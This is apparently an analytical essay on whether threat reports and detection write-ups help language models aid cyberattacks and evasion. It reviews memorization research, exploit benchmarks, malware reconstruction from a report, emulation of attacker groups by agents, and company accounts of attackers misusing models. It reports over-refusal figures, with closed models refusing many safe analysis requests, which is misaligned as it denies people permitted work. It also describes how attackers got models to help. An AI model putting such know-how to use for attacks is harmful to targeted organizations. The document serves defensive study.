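Even with no leaks, the scores would not measure evasion. Most of the tests consist of questions about facts or classifications, such as which weakness a vulnerability has, which technique a description matches, or which measure reduces a risk. None requires the model to carry out an attack while detection software is running. Weerawardhena and colleagues also sorted the questions in common security tests by topic and found far too many about application security and too few about security operations, the daily monitoring and response that an attacker has to evade.

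These tests also don't give the models a report, so the scores apply only to the column of the invented uplift example where the attacker doesn't supply one. A higher score could mean that the model would save an attacker a search, or that it could provide information the search would not have found.

Ovadia and colleagues ran one test of how often a model refused requests for help with attacks or handled them safely. The share of such responses rose from 75.8 percent for Qwen3-8B to 85.3 percent for the final MiST model of the same size. This is reassuring about whether the model would help attackers, but it doesn't show how useful its help would be to someone who got past the refusals.

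It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from threat reports. MiST shows that a mixture of reports, records, catalogs and detection rules improves scores, but not how much each source contributes. Ovadia and colleagues varied the training stages and the kinds of rewriting but kept the sources the same, and they say they did not fully measure the effect of the mixture. *CYLENS* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) does not help answer the question either. Its models were trained on up to 271,570 "threat reports", but language models had written these from vulnerability records and related data, in the style of real reports.

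None of these experiments isolates the effect of published threat reports. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model the same way, except that one copy's training data would contain other security text of equal length in place of the reports. They could also train a pair that differed only in the detection rules and advice in the training data. To learn about evasion, they would then have to give both copies the same attack exercise against working detection software and count how often each one finished without triggering an alert.

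## Do models remember individual reports?

A model trained on a threat report may be able to repeat its wording or state a fact found only in that report. Even if it can do neither, it may be slightly better at recognizing the kind of attack the report describes. Removing the report from the training data would remove a fact found only there, but not a skill learned from hundreds of reports. Research suggests that language models rarely repeat documents that appeared only a few times in their training data. They store more rare facts than researchers used to think, but often fail to produce them when asked. They do best on knowledge that appears in many documents.

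### Testing for wording, facts and skills

Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a passage of training text word for word. To test for it, researchers give a model the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues with the original words, a procedure called extraction. If it does, and could not have guessed the rest, it has memorized the passage. If it doesn't, the passage may still be in the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that tests miss a lot of memorization when they check only the continuation produced by picking the most likely word at each step, because the model may reproduce the passage in some of many varied attempts. The choice of passage also affects the result. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models recalled the openings of repeated texts much better than passages taken from random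 points in them.

Short answers are easier to guess. A model that completes "Cozy" with "Bear" may have learned this nickname for a Russian espionage group from any of thousands of pages. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses a metric that adjusts for how likely a text already was. By that metric, up to 90 percent of the short names that an ordinary extraction test counts as memorized were not memorized.

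To test whether a model recalls a fact, researchers ask about it in their own words, without supplying the document. A correct answer doesn't show where the model learned the fact. To find out, researchers could in principle train two models, one with the document and one without, and compare their answers. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls the difference counterfactual memorization. Doing this for every document would take far too much compute, so some researchers leave out whole subsets of the data at once.

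An easier test is to ask a model for something nobody could guess. In capture-the-flag contests, players solve security puzzles to find a secret string, the flag, and many later publish walkthroughs. *Reveree* (2026) gave models only a puzzle's description and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, got 7.4 percent of the flags from the picoCTF contest exactly right, which would be two flags if the set had 27 puzzles, as the published percentages suggest. GPT-5 got none exactly right, and no model gave an exact flag from a second collection. So a current model can recall a unique string from public security writing, but it seldom does.

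Testing a general skill requires material that did not exist when the model was trained. In *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the type of weakness behind 2,000 vulnerabilities published between January and July 2025. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, answered 71.3 percent correctly. It cannot have memorized those vulnerabilities' descriptions, so it must have applied what it had learned from older ones.

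### Repetition and size

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. The more often a text appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to reproduce it, a finding that *FictionalQA* (2025) traces through studies going back to 2019. Larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions to do so.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) confirms that larger models memorize more in several newer families of open models. Each doubling of model size adds roughly the same amount to the memorization rate. But OLMo 3 memorized less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, so newer and more capable models don't necessarily recite more of their training data. Some earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorize range from 0.1 to 10 percent, depending on the model, the data and the test.

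Models memorize some texts far more completely than average. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers reconstructed certain copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models. Famous books probably appear on the web in many copies and quotations, but few threat reports do.

Developers can reduce repetition by removing copies from the training data (deduplication). In a 2022 experiment described in the *Landscape* survey, models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. However, according to *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), most of what models memorize from large corpora comes from near-duplicates, which differ slightly from each other, rather than from exact copies.

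A model's weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates this capacity and finds that a model memorizes less of each document as the training set grows. As an invented example, suppose each weight can hold 4 bits, and a model with 1 trillion weights trains on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves 4 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.27 bits per token, or about 1,070 bits for a report of 4,000 tokens. English text takes roughly one bit per character under very good compression, so the model would have room for about 1,000 of the report's 20,000 or so characters. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on the same data, would have room for eight or nine characters. A real model does not divide its capacity equally, and a document that appears often takes a larger share.

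The same study also tested models on text they had never seen. When the deduplicated training set was large enough, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones. The remaining successes came from general knowledge of how such texts continue.

### Rare facts

Older studies found that models do poorly on questions about facts that rarely appear in their training data, and researchers usually concluded that the models had not stored those facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

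To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage before the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the article's order and two in reverse. If a report names a group and then its malware, for example, a reversed question would give the malware and ask for the group. The model had eight attempts at each question, and it counted as knowing the fact only if most of its gradable answers to all four were correct.

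GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent of them. When they reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11 or 12 percent. Rare facts were harder to recall, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show.

| | Facts from the least-visited fifth of pages | Facts from the most-visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
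| Recalled without reasoning, among stored facts | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

For an attacker, recall matters more than storage, because someone who can supply the passage leading up to a fact probably has the report already. The results may also overstate how much models remember from threat reports. Developers value Wikipedia, and other websites copy even its little-visited pages, whereas a technical detail may appear only in one company's blog post. Smaller models store far less. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to store 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the version with 27 billion.

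### One report and its copies

To see how these findings apply to a single report, suppose a security company publishes one about a group of attackers. A web corpus contains the page ten times because it combines ten snapshots of the web. Six other sites have reposted the report with their own headings and small changes. Twenty news articles summarize it, naming the group and its targets but leaving out the advice on detection. Three hundred reports on other groups describe the same general method of attack. The table shows how often each kind of content would appear in a model's training data.

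| Content | No copies removed | Identical copies removed | Near-copies also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, and details found only in the full report | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| The group's name and targets | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| The general method of attack | 316 | 307 | 301 |

Full deduplication removes 94 percent of the model's exposure to the exact wording but only 5 percent of its exposure to the method. The model would then be unlikely to reproduce the report word for word. It might have stored a detail from the detection advice, but it probably wouldn't give that detail in answer to a general question. It would be more likely to identify the group's targets, and it could almost certainly describe the method, even without this report in its training data.

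A developer can also repeat material on purpose, as the MiST project did by rewriting its documents. A detail that appeared once on the web could then appear many times in training.

### With the report and without it

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models both with threat reports provided and from memory. The 350 reports covered campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020, and were old enough that they should have been in the models' training data. The three models were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, which all came out in 2024 and are now well behind the best.

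In one task, the model received a full report, about 3,000 words long on average. It had to name the group, the campaign's start date, the attack vectors (how the group got in) and the CVE numbers (standard public identifiers) of the vulnerabilities it exploited. In the other task, the model received only a group's name and description, and had to supply the group's country, its goals, and the vulnerabilities and attack vectors it had used. The table gives recall, the share of the correct answers that the models found.

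| Detail | Report supplied | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| CVE numbers | 87–90% | 6–17% |
| Attack vectors | 74–83% | 52–58% |
| Country | Not asked | 70–78% |
| Goals | Not asked | 72–85% |

The models did worst from memory on CVE numbers, which are arbitrary and can't be worked out. Between 79 and 90 percent of the CVE numbers they gave from memory were wrong, compared with 28 to 33 percent when they had the report. They did much better from memory on broad facts that many pages repeat. Some of those facts are also easy to guess, since a large share of such groups are spies, and the description may have given hints.

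Answering from memory was also the harder task, because the model had to list the vulnerabilities from all of a group's campaigns in the dataset. With a report, it had to find only those from one campaign. Some low scores may also reflect confusion about the question. When Mezzi and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt, Gemini's score for naming a group's type (such as criminal or state-backed) rose from 2 to 54 percent. But even with the examples, recall of CVE numbers was at most 24 percent for every model, so confusion can explain only a small part of the gap between the two tasks.

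### Newer models

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, on the same collection of reports. When given the report, GPT-6.1-Sol found 90 percent of the CVE numbers, about the same as the 2024 models. It also listed many numbers that the report mentioned only as background, which Qian counted as errors. Across the models and types of detail, only about 1 percent of the errors had no basis in the text.

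Qian did not test the models on memory alone, and nobody seems to have published such a test on models from late 2026. The nearest evidence is from 2025, when Alam and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 100 public reports as anonymous lists of behavior and asked models which group was responsible. GPT-5 named the right group 39 percent of the time from memory and 63 percent with web search. With only 100 reports, chance could shift either figure by about 10 points. On 500 short attack scenarios, GPT-5 identified the ATT&CK technique 76 percent of the time from memory, and search added less than 4 points. Search therefore helped much more when the answer depended on what particular groups had done.

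*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast. Without any lookup, GPT-5 scored 0.83 out of 1 at identifying the ATT&CK techniques in passages from threat reports. Yet ten models averaged only 4.5 percent when they had to work from memory to link entries in different public catalogs, such as a vulnerability and its type of weakness. With a search method designed for the task, they averaged 97 percent.

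The 4.5 percent figure may understate how much the models knew. GPT-5 scored 0.15 at matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness in this study, but 71.6 percent on a very similar task in AthenaBench. Such gaps can arise from how a test is run. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight security benchmarks by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), shows that a single choice in the setup can change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. One benchmark cut off each response at the first line break, which left one reasoning model with no answers. Comparisons within a study, where the questions and scoring stay the same, are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

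There is only slight evidence that models remember individual detection rules. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) had models write rules for network traffic and found that some rules contained internet addresses that were not in the material supplied. The paper offers the hypothesis that the models had memorized parts of public rules. Finding the same addresses in public rules would support this, but a model can also make up an address.

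### What goes out of date

A model's weights contain nothing from after its training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of vulnerabilities reported in 2025 at more than 48,000. Almost none of them would appear in training data that ended in 2024. Attackers also change their tools. COLDRIVER, for example, replaced its exposed malware within five days.

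Meng and colleagues studied how models fail at threat intelligence tasks. Unfamiliar patterns from emerging threats caused trouble in 22 percent of cases for general-purpose models and 28 percent for specialized security agents. Conflicts between outdated and recent evidence affected 18 percent of cases for the general models and 10 percent for the agents. In one example, an agent expected attackers to use an older tool after they had switched to a newer one.

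A model's knowledge of which behaviors go undetected is likely to become outdated faster than its knowledge of which are detected. If a model learned in 2025 that a public rule detects some behavior, defenders are probably still looking for it a year later, because they have little reason to drop a rule that works. If the model learned of no rule for another behavior, that was weak evidence that nobody was watching for it, and the evidence gets weaker every month after the training cutoff because a vendor may have added a rule. An attacker who relies on the model's answer can't tell from it that it is out of date.

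General principles last much longer. Intruders still have to get into a network, move between computers and communicate with their own servers, and defenders still watch for these steps. In AthenaBench, GPT-4o identified weakness types in the 2025 vulnerabilities almost as well as the newer GPT-5 (71.3 versus 71.6 percent). Cheng and colleagues also divided their questions by date. Without lookup, scores for identifying techniques were 0.63 on older reports and 0.58 on newer ones, a small difference for a sample of 60 questions.

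Defenses can also be slow to change, as Conti's reuse of a publicized approach showed, so an old report may describe a technique that still works against some organizations. A model's training can't be used to identify which organizations those are.

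## What does a report add when a model reads it at the moment of use?

An attacker who supplies a report with the request doesn't depend on what the model remembers. In Mezzi and colleagues' tests, models found most of the CVE numbers when they had the report but few from memory. But answering questions about a report is easier than using it in an attack. Since 2025, researchers have given models threat reports, catalog entries and demonstrations of software flaws, and asked them to produce working attacks. Only one of these experiments compared results with and without the document, and it concerned software flaws rather than detection.

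### Rebuilding malware from a report

Trend Micro's *The Espionage Toolkit of Earth Alux* describes the malware of a China-linked group that spies on organizations in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. In 2025 Flores and colleagues gave this analysis to a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, and tried to recreate the toolkit. In an interview for *How 'Vibe-Coded' Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* (Williams, 2025), Robert McArdle, who directs the research team, says the idea came from his staff's use of AI to write quick prototypes. The code got better as their specifications got more detailed, and McArdle realized that a detailed malware analysis is, in effect, a specification for the malware.

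The assistant wrote code that imitated several parts of the toolkit, including its main backdoor. Flores and colleagues say that the code resembled the original, as far as the published analysis described it. The code was a starting point that someone with technical skill still had to turn into a working tool, but McArdle described the remaining work to the trade news site ITPro as "a little bit of tweaking". Both descriptions can be true, because a correction that is small for a malware researcher may be impossible for a beginner.

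Flores and colleagues had no control. They did not ask the same assistant for a similar backdoor without the report, so we don't know how much of the code it could have written anyway. They tried one report, and they don't give a success rate or measure how close the imitation was. They also did not test the imitation against security products. The experiment shows that a 2025 model could turn a report into a useful draft, but it doesn't measure uplift or evasion.

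ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* goes further and presents the practice as something attackers already do, although here it was done by Trend Micro's own researchers. In the article, McArdle cites forum discussions and malware samples as evidence that criminals write code with AI, but gives no evidence that they supply it with reports. Attackers' prompt logs, which Biasini (2026) analyzes for Cisco Talos in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, are better evidence of what they ask for. Williams writes that criminals can produce convincing imitations in minutes and that these evade conventional detection, but the experiment tested neither claim.

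### Does more detail help?

McArdle told ITPro that the more low-level detail a report contains, the more closely an AI can reconstruct the malware. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some numbers on this from a defensive experiment. Security teams sometimes rehearse a known group's attack on their own network to see whether their defenses catch it, and the paper describes a system that prepares such rehearsals from threat reports. A language model reads the report and a description of the test network, then writes a sequence of attack steps. The system runs the steps, and the model gets up to three attempts to fix any that fail.

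Choi and colleagues used 11 reports from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which average about 30,800 words and describe real intrusions in great detail. They also used ten reports from an earlier project's collection, where reports average about 5,600 words. The table gives the share of steps that ran successfully with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that reproduced the Korean reports most fully.

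| Reports | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 11 long Korean reports | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| 10 reports from the earlier project | 32.9% | 65.2% |

The first-attempt rate was twice as high with the long reports, which fits McArdle's claim. But the two sets came from different publishers and needed different test networks, and the Korean reports follow ATT&CK's structure unusually closely. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the four longest Korean reports averaged a first-attempt rate of 63.9 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for the four shortest. However, the longest ones describe the most complex attacks, which may hide a benefit from their extra detail.

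Repair narrowed the gap between the two sets from 37 to 19 percentage points. A model that can try a step, read the error message and try again can apparently make up for some of what a report leaves out. A publisher who removes details will therefore hinder an attacker less if the attacker's model can experiment.

The percentages measure how many steps ran, but not whether security software would have detected them, because Choi and colleagues switched that software off on the test machines to keep it from interfering with their measurements. They also did not test the system without a report. Preparing a rehearsal took about three minutes and cost $0.35 in model fees, so even a small benefit would make a report worth supplying.

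### Copycats and attribution

Flores and colleagues also worried about attribution, which means identifying who is behind an attack. Investigators compare the code, servers and methods used in an attack with those of known groups. Attackers have long planted false clues. For example, some North Korean groups have put Russian-language text in their malware. A model can make this kind of deception faster and more precise by copying details from a published report. *Vibe malware*, an article on the German technology news site heise, concludes that the method looks more attractive to groups that want to mislead investigators than to newcomers, because the code still needs reworking.

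Flores and colleagues think copying mainly misleads analysts who rely only on tradecraft or indicators of compromise. They recommend the diamond model, which describes an attack by its adversary, infrastructure, capabilities and victims. McArdle told Williams that an attribution linking all four is probably right, while one that only matches files will be wrong much more often than before. A report describes the original group's capabilities to a copycat but doesn't give the copycat control of that group's servers or a reason to attack the same victims.

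*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents imitate five hacking groups in simulated attacks, using instructions drawn from ATT&CK's public profiles of those groups. Three of the groups were Russian, one was Chinese and one was North Korean, and all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each imitated group attacked a simulated company network and a simulated military network, once against each of two AI defenders, for a total of 20 runs. The attackers broke into the company network every time. Every run against the military network, which was divided into separate zones, ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

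On the company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appear in the ATT&CK profile of the group they imitated, depending on the group. Balassone and colleagues consider this close enough for someone to mistake the agents for the real groups. Their other results make this less convincing, because the agents all started with the same techniques, whichever group they imitated, and used at most about a third of the relevant techniques in a profile. The researchers themselves call the resulting footprint "too generic" for a defender to tell one group from another.

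They also did not run an agent without a profile, so it is unclear how much of the match came from the instructions. Large, well-studied groups have long profiles full of common techniques. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of the techniques in an ordinary attack appear in a particular group's profile. Then about 60 percent of the techniques used by an agent that ignored its instructions would still match. The model had probably also learned about these famous groups in training, which makes it harder to tell what the supplied profile added.

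None of the agents used traditional evasion techniques, although ATT&CK documents such techniques for several of the groups. A public profile of a stealthy group was therefore not enough to make this model behave stealthily. The agents may not have tried, since Balassone and colleagues leave stealth-focused instructions to future work. In at least three runs they also had no need to, because the defender never noticed the attack. These results come from one attacking model, in a project led by Alias Robotics, which develops the agents.

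Copying can also help defenders. McArdle expects AI-written malware to repeat behavior the model has already seen, so a rule that detects one attack might also catch later ones. Nobody tested this on the Earth Alux imitation, but a faithful copy should trigger the detection rules in the report it came from.

### An experiment with a control

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that the Trend Micro experiment lacked. They gave models a flaw in real software or a contest puzzle and asked for an exploit, code that uses a flaw to do something unauthorized. In half of the attempts, the model also received a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Publishers often release such demonstrations, some of which leave an attacker much less work than others.

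Saebo and colleagues use a Task Weaponization Score from 1 to 4 to estimate how much work remains between a correct, minimal proof of concept and actual misuse.

| Score | What the proof of concept does | Who could finish the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows that the flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | An expert exploit developer, after major new research |
| 2 | Gives limited control over the program | A seasoned vulnerability researcher |
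| 3 | Gives a powerful capability that still needs adapting | An experienced offensive security engineer |
| 4 | Causes the harm itself, or would after a trivial change | A competent engineer or even a basic operator |

Three security experts scored each of the benchmark's 430 tasks. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5 percent of the time, but agreed 82.4 percent of the time on whether a task belonged in the lower half of the scale (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Which half a task falls in is therefore more reliable than its exact score.

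The comparison used 76 of these tasks and two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, which anyone can download and run. With or without the proof of concept, the model had the program's source code and a description of the flaw, but no internet access. Saebo and colleagues counted an exploit only if it worked on a vulnerable copy of the program and failed on a repaired one, which showed that it used the intended flaw.

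| Score | Tasks | DeepSeek, without → with | MiMo, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 15 → 26 | 21 → 26 |
| 3 | 24 | 14 → 17 | 11 → 18 |
| 1 | 12 | No successes | No successes |

(Saebo and colleagues show the results for the 13 tasks with a score of 2 only in a chart.)

These results suggest that uplift depends on how finished the published artifact is. DeepSeek gained 41 percentage points at score 4 and 13 at score 3. MiMo, however, gained more from the less finished material, with 29 points at score 3 and 19 at score 4, because it already solved 21 of the 27 tasks at score 4 without help and had only six left to gain.

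It is fairer to measure the gain as a share of the tasks that each model had failed without help. At score 4, that share was 11 of 12 for DeepSeek and 5 of 6 for MiMo. At score 3, it was 3 of 10 for DeepSeek and 7 of 13 for MiMo. By this measure, the more finished proofs of concept helped both models more. Proofs of concept also saved work on tasks that the models could solve without them. At both scores, supplying one greatly reduced the amount of text the models typically processed.

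The comparison between scores, unlike the one within each score, is between different flaws, and a flaw whose minimal demonstration only crashes a program may also be harder to exploit. Nine of the 12 tasks at score 1 had no known exploit to check against, so some of them may have been impossible. To separate the effect of a more complete demonstration from the difficulty of the flaw, researchers would have to supply demonstrations of the same flaw at several stages of completion. The groups of tasks are also small enough that chance could affect the results.

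Many of the flaws come from public collections, and the models may have trained on material about them, so some of the successes without a proof of concept may reflect what the models remembered. The experiment compares the same model with and without the document, as does a row in the invented example of uplift near the start. It doesn't measure what training on the document adds.

### Which models would help?

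Saebo and colleagues also ran ten models on the whole benchmark to see what the models would refuse. Each task had three parts: analyzing the code for a flaw, writing a proof of concept and writing an exploit. The researchers classed all analyses and any proofs of concept that scored 1 or 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. They also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe requests. A model that accepted every request for analysis and refused everything else would refuse 27 percent of the safe requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to this, at 28 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 62 percent, so it also refused many requests for analysis.

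The other two closed models helped with some risky requests but were poor at distinguishing risky requests from safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the lower-risk proofs of concept more often than the higher-risk ones (93 versus 76 percent). Across the closed models, 99.5 percent of refusals came from the provider's filters rather than from the model's own answer.

The three open-weight models each refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests, and they completed 59 to 64 percent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. An attacker with a published report or proof of concept can therefore use a capable model even if the leading services refuse to help. Filtering the training data would not prevent this either, because a filtered model can still use text that the attacker supplies.

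The refusals also limit what the experiment can show about uplift. It compared results with and without a proof of concept for only two open-weight models, so it doesn't measure uplift for the strongest closed models.

### Do stronger models need it less?

MiMo's results at score 4 suggest that a model gains less from a published artifact if it can already do the work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 898 tasks. In each task, the model received a program, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggered the flaw, and had two hours to produce a working exploit. Given the same material, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times. The other four models succeeded between 4 and 15 times, partly because some of them refused or gave up early.

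So a stronger model can use rougher material, which can raise uplift, but it may also need the material less, which can lower uplift. A weak model fails with or without a crude demonstration, a better one may succeed only with it, and a still better one may succeed either way. Uplift from the same document would then rise as models improve and later fall. DeepSeek and MiMo were at the start of this progression on the score 1 tasks, where they never succeeded, and MiMo was near the end of it on the score 4 tasks.

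In ExploitGym, models often broke into the program through a different flaw from the one the researchers had described. Mythos Preview got in 226 times, 69 of them through another flaw, and GPT-5.5 got in 210 times, 90 of them that way. Studying the supplied flaw still sometimes led the model to a better one nearby, though. The benchmark lets researchers withhold the description or the triggering input, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison of results with and without them. It is therefore plausible that the strongest models can do without published material, but this has not been tested directly, and several stronger models have come out since.

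### From software flaws to detection

These results apply only partly to writing about detection. A proof of concept is an unfinished piece of an attack that a model can continue. The part of a threat report that describes the attack is similar, which is why Flores and colleagues could use a report as a specification. But a model that builds an attack from a report produces a copy of a known attack, which defenders are more likely to recognize.

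A complete detection rule also gives a model more usable detail than a statement that defenders watch for a certain behavior. But neither is part of an attack, and even a complete rule covers only one of the checks an intruder may face.

It is hard to predict how much a detection write-up will help an attacker, because evasion has to succeed at every step, whereas an exploit has to work only once. Suppose an intrusion has 27 steps, about the average in Choi and colleagues' rehearsals with Sonnet 4.5, and each step independently has a 2 percent chance of alerting an analyst. The whole intrusion then goes unnoticed 58 percent of the time (0.98²⁷). A write-up that let the attacker make one step completely safe would raise this only to 59 percent. But if that step had a 50 percent chance of raising an alert, the write-up would double the attacker's chance of going unnoticed, from 30 to 59 percent.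 A write-up therefore helps an attacker most when the check it describes would otherwise have caught them. These probabilities are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the same write-up could help very little against one organization and a lot against another.

An attacker trying to evade detection also gets less feedback than a model does in these tests. In Choi and colleagues' system, the model saw error messages and repaired its steps. In many of the CyberDualEval tasks, it could try its work on a running program. An alert normally goes to the defender, and the attacker may learn of it only when the defender responds. Conti bought security products partly to find out in advance what would trigger an alert. Without such feedback, a model can't repair its mistakes in the same way, so gains measured in tests with plenty of feedback may overstate what a document would add to evasion.

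ExploitGym also shows that defenses can make supplied material much less useful. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard software protections switched on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The models had the same information about the flaw but also had to get past the protections. These protections block attacks rather than report them, so detection software may not reduce successes by the same amount.

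None of these experiments directly tested whether a threat report's section on detection helps a model evade detection. A direct test would give a model the same report with and without that section, and compare how often the model's attacks succeeded without triggering an alert.

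## What do real attacks show about AI, public reports and evasion?

Until someone runs such a test, the nearest evidence comes from real attacks. In 2026, security and AI companies published accounts of how attackers use language models, based on prompt logs, exposed servers, banned accounts and investigations at victim organizations. Several describe attackers who gave a model public material about software flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the most detailed accounts, does not mention an attacker giving a model a threat report or a detection rule in any of its hacking cases.

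### Does AI make up for a lack of skill?

The least skilled attackers seemed to have the most to gain from a model that could explain published material to them. Cisco Talos has evidence on this from attackers' own computers, where coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of the user's prompts. Biasini and his coworkers collected such logs and found three main activities: writing malware, running criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and searching for vulnerabilities, sometimes for the bug bounties that companies pay for reporting them.

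The attacker's skill largely determined the result. Novices got malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they had trouble improving them. Advanced attackers got sophisticated work out of the models. Refusals probably don't explain the gap, because most attackers got the models to comply. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them where Talos could collect them, so careful attackers, who are likely to think harder about evasion, may be missing.

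Anthropic seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its investigators studied accounts that used its Claude models for hacking between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

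Comparing the samples makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. A novice whose malware barely worked could appear in Talos's logs but would be unlikely to appear in Anthropic's selection. Some of the people Anthropic describes were also far from beginners. One espionage group included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. AI may let one capable person do the work of a team but give much less help to someone who can't judge or correct its output.

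GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* describes a larger sample of 832 cases, in which Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This sample has a similar limit because it includes only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so it probably underrepresents people who asked a few questions and left. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's September report also gives no overall figures for misuse.

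### Faster attacks with familiar methods

The September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on incident investigations by Mandiant, which Google owns, and on Google's tracking of attackers and activity detected on its platforms. CyberInsider describes the report's main example, an attacker who used a coding chatbot and written instructions to build and launch a mass credential theft campaign in less than six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials. Google's researchers thought the speed and independence of the AI agents mattered, but did not consider the hacking techniques new. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that also releases some of its malware publicly.

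In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets from start to finish. By the Google Threat Intelligence Group's November edition, Google had found an exposed server with a system that came close. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system examined new patches for popular web applications, looked for the flaw each patch repaired, then wrote and ran an exploit, all without human involvement. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a patch shows which code the developer changed. Even so, Google says the intrusions themselves work as before, with attackers still relying on stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

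Anthropic likewise found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, and the attacks it describes relied on familiar methods such as phishing and breaking in through exposed services. Attackers who get in with stolen passwords or through systems that lack updates may not need special knowledge of detection. They rely on victims who have missed a security precaution, and AI helps them find and exploit more of these victims.

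Many attackers also made little effort to hide. Google says that the automated attack systems it saw "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier as the tools and models improve. Markovic reports that defenders also have to deal with a flood of AI-written exploits that don't work.

### What public material did attackers use?

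Several of the cases do involve public security material. The table lists the ones closest to an attacker using a threat report.

| Attacker | Public material | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed attackers | Over 85,000 old vulnerability cases | Finding flaws in code | Google, May 2026 |
| APT45 (North Korea) | Known vulnerabilities and proofs of concept | Checking that exploits work | Google, May 2026 |
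| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Earlier proofs of concept | Suggesting where new flaws might be | Anthropic |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Bug-bounty submissions | Researching particular targets | Anthropic |
| Unnamed operator with notes in Russian | Software patches | Writing exploits | Markovic |

The first case is the closest to an attacker supplying a document as context. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May edition describes attackers experimenting with a free add-on for Anthropic's coding assistant. The add-on contains a condensed collection of cases that researchers reported to WooYun, a Chinese bug-bounty platform, between 2010 and 2016. Google says the cases steer the model to examine code as an experienced researcher would and to look for errors it might otherwise not prioritize. Google is describing how the add-on works and does not report how many more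 flaws the attackers found with it.

The collection is old and public, so models may well have trained on some of the same cases, but the attackers still thought it worth supplying. That fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often store facts they fail to recall when asked, although the attackers may just have been trying whatever was free.

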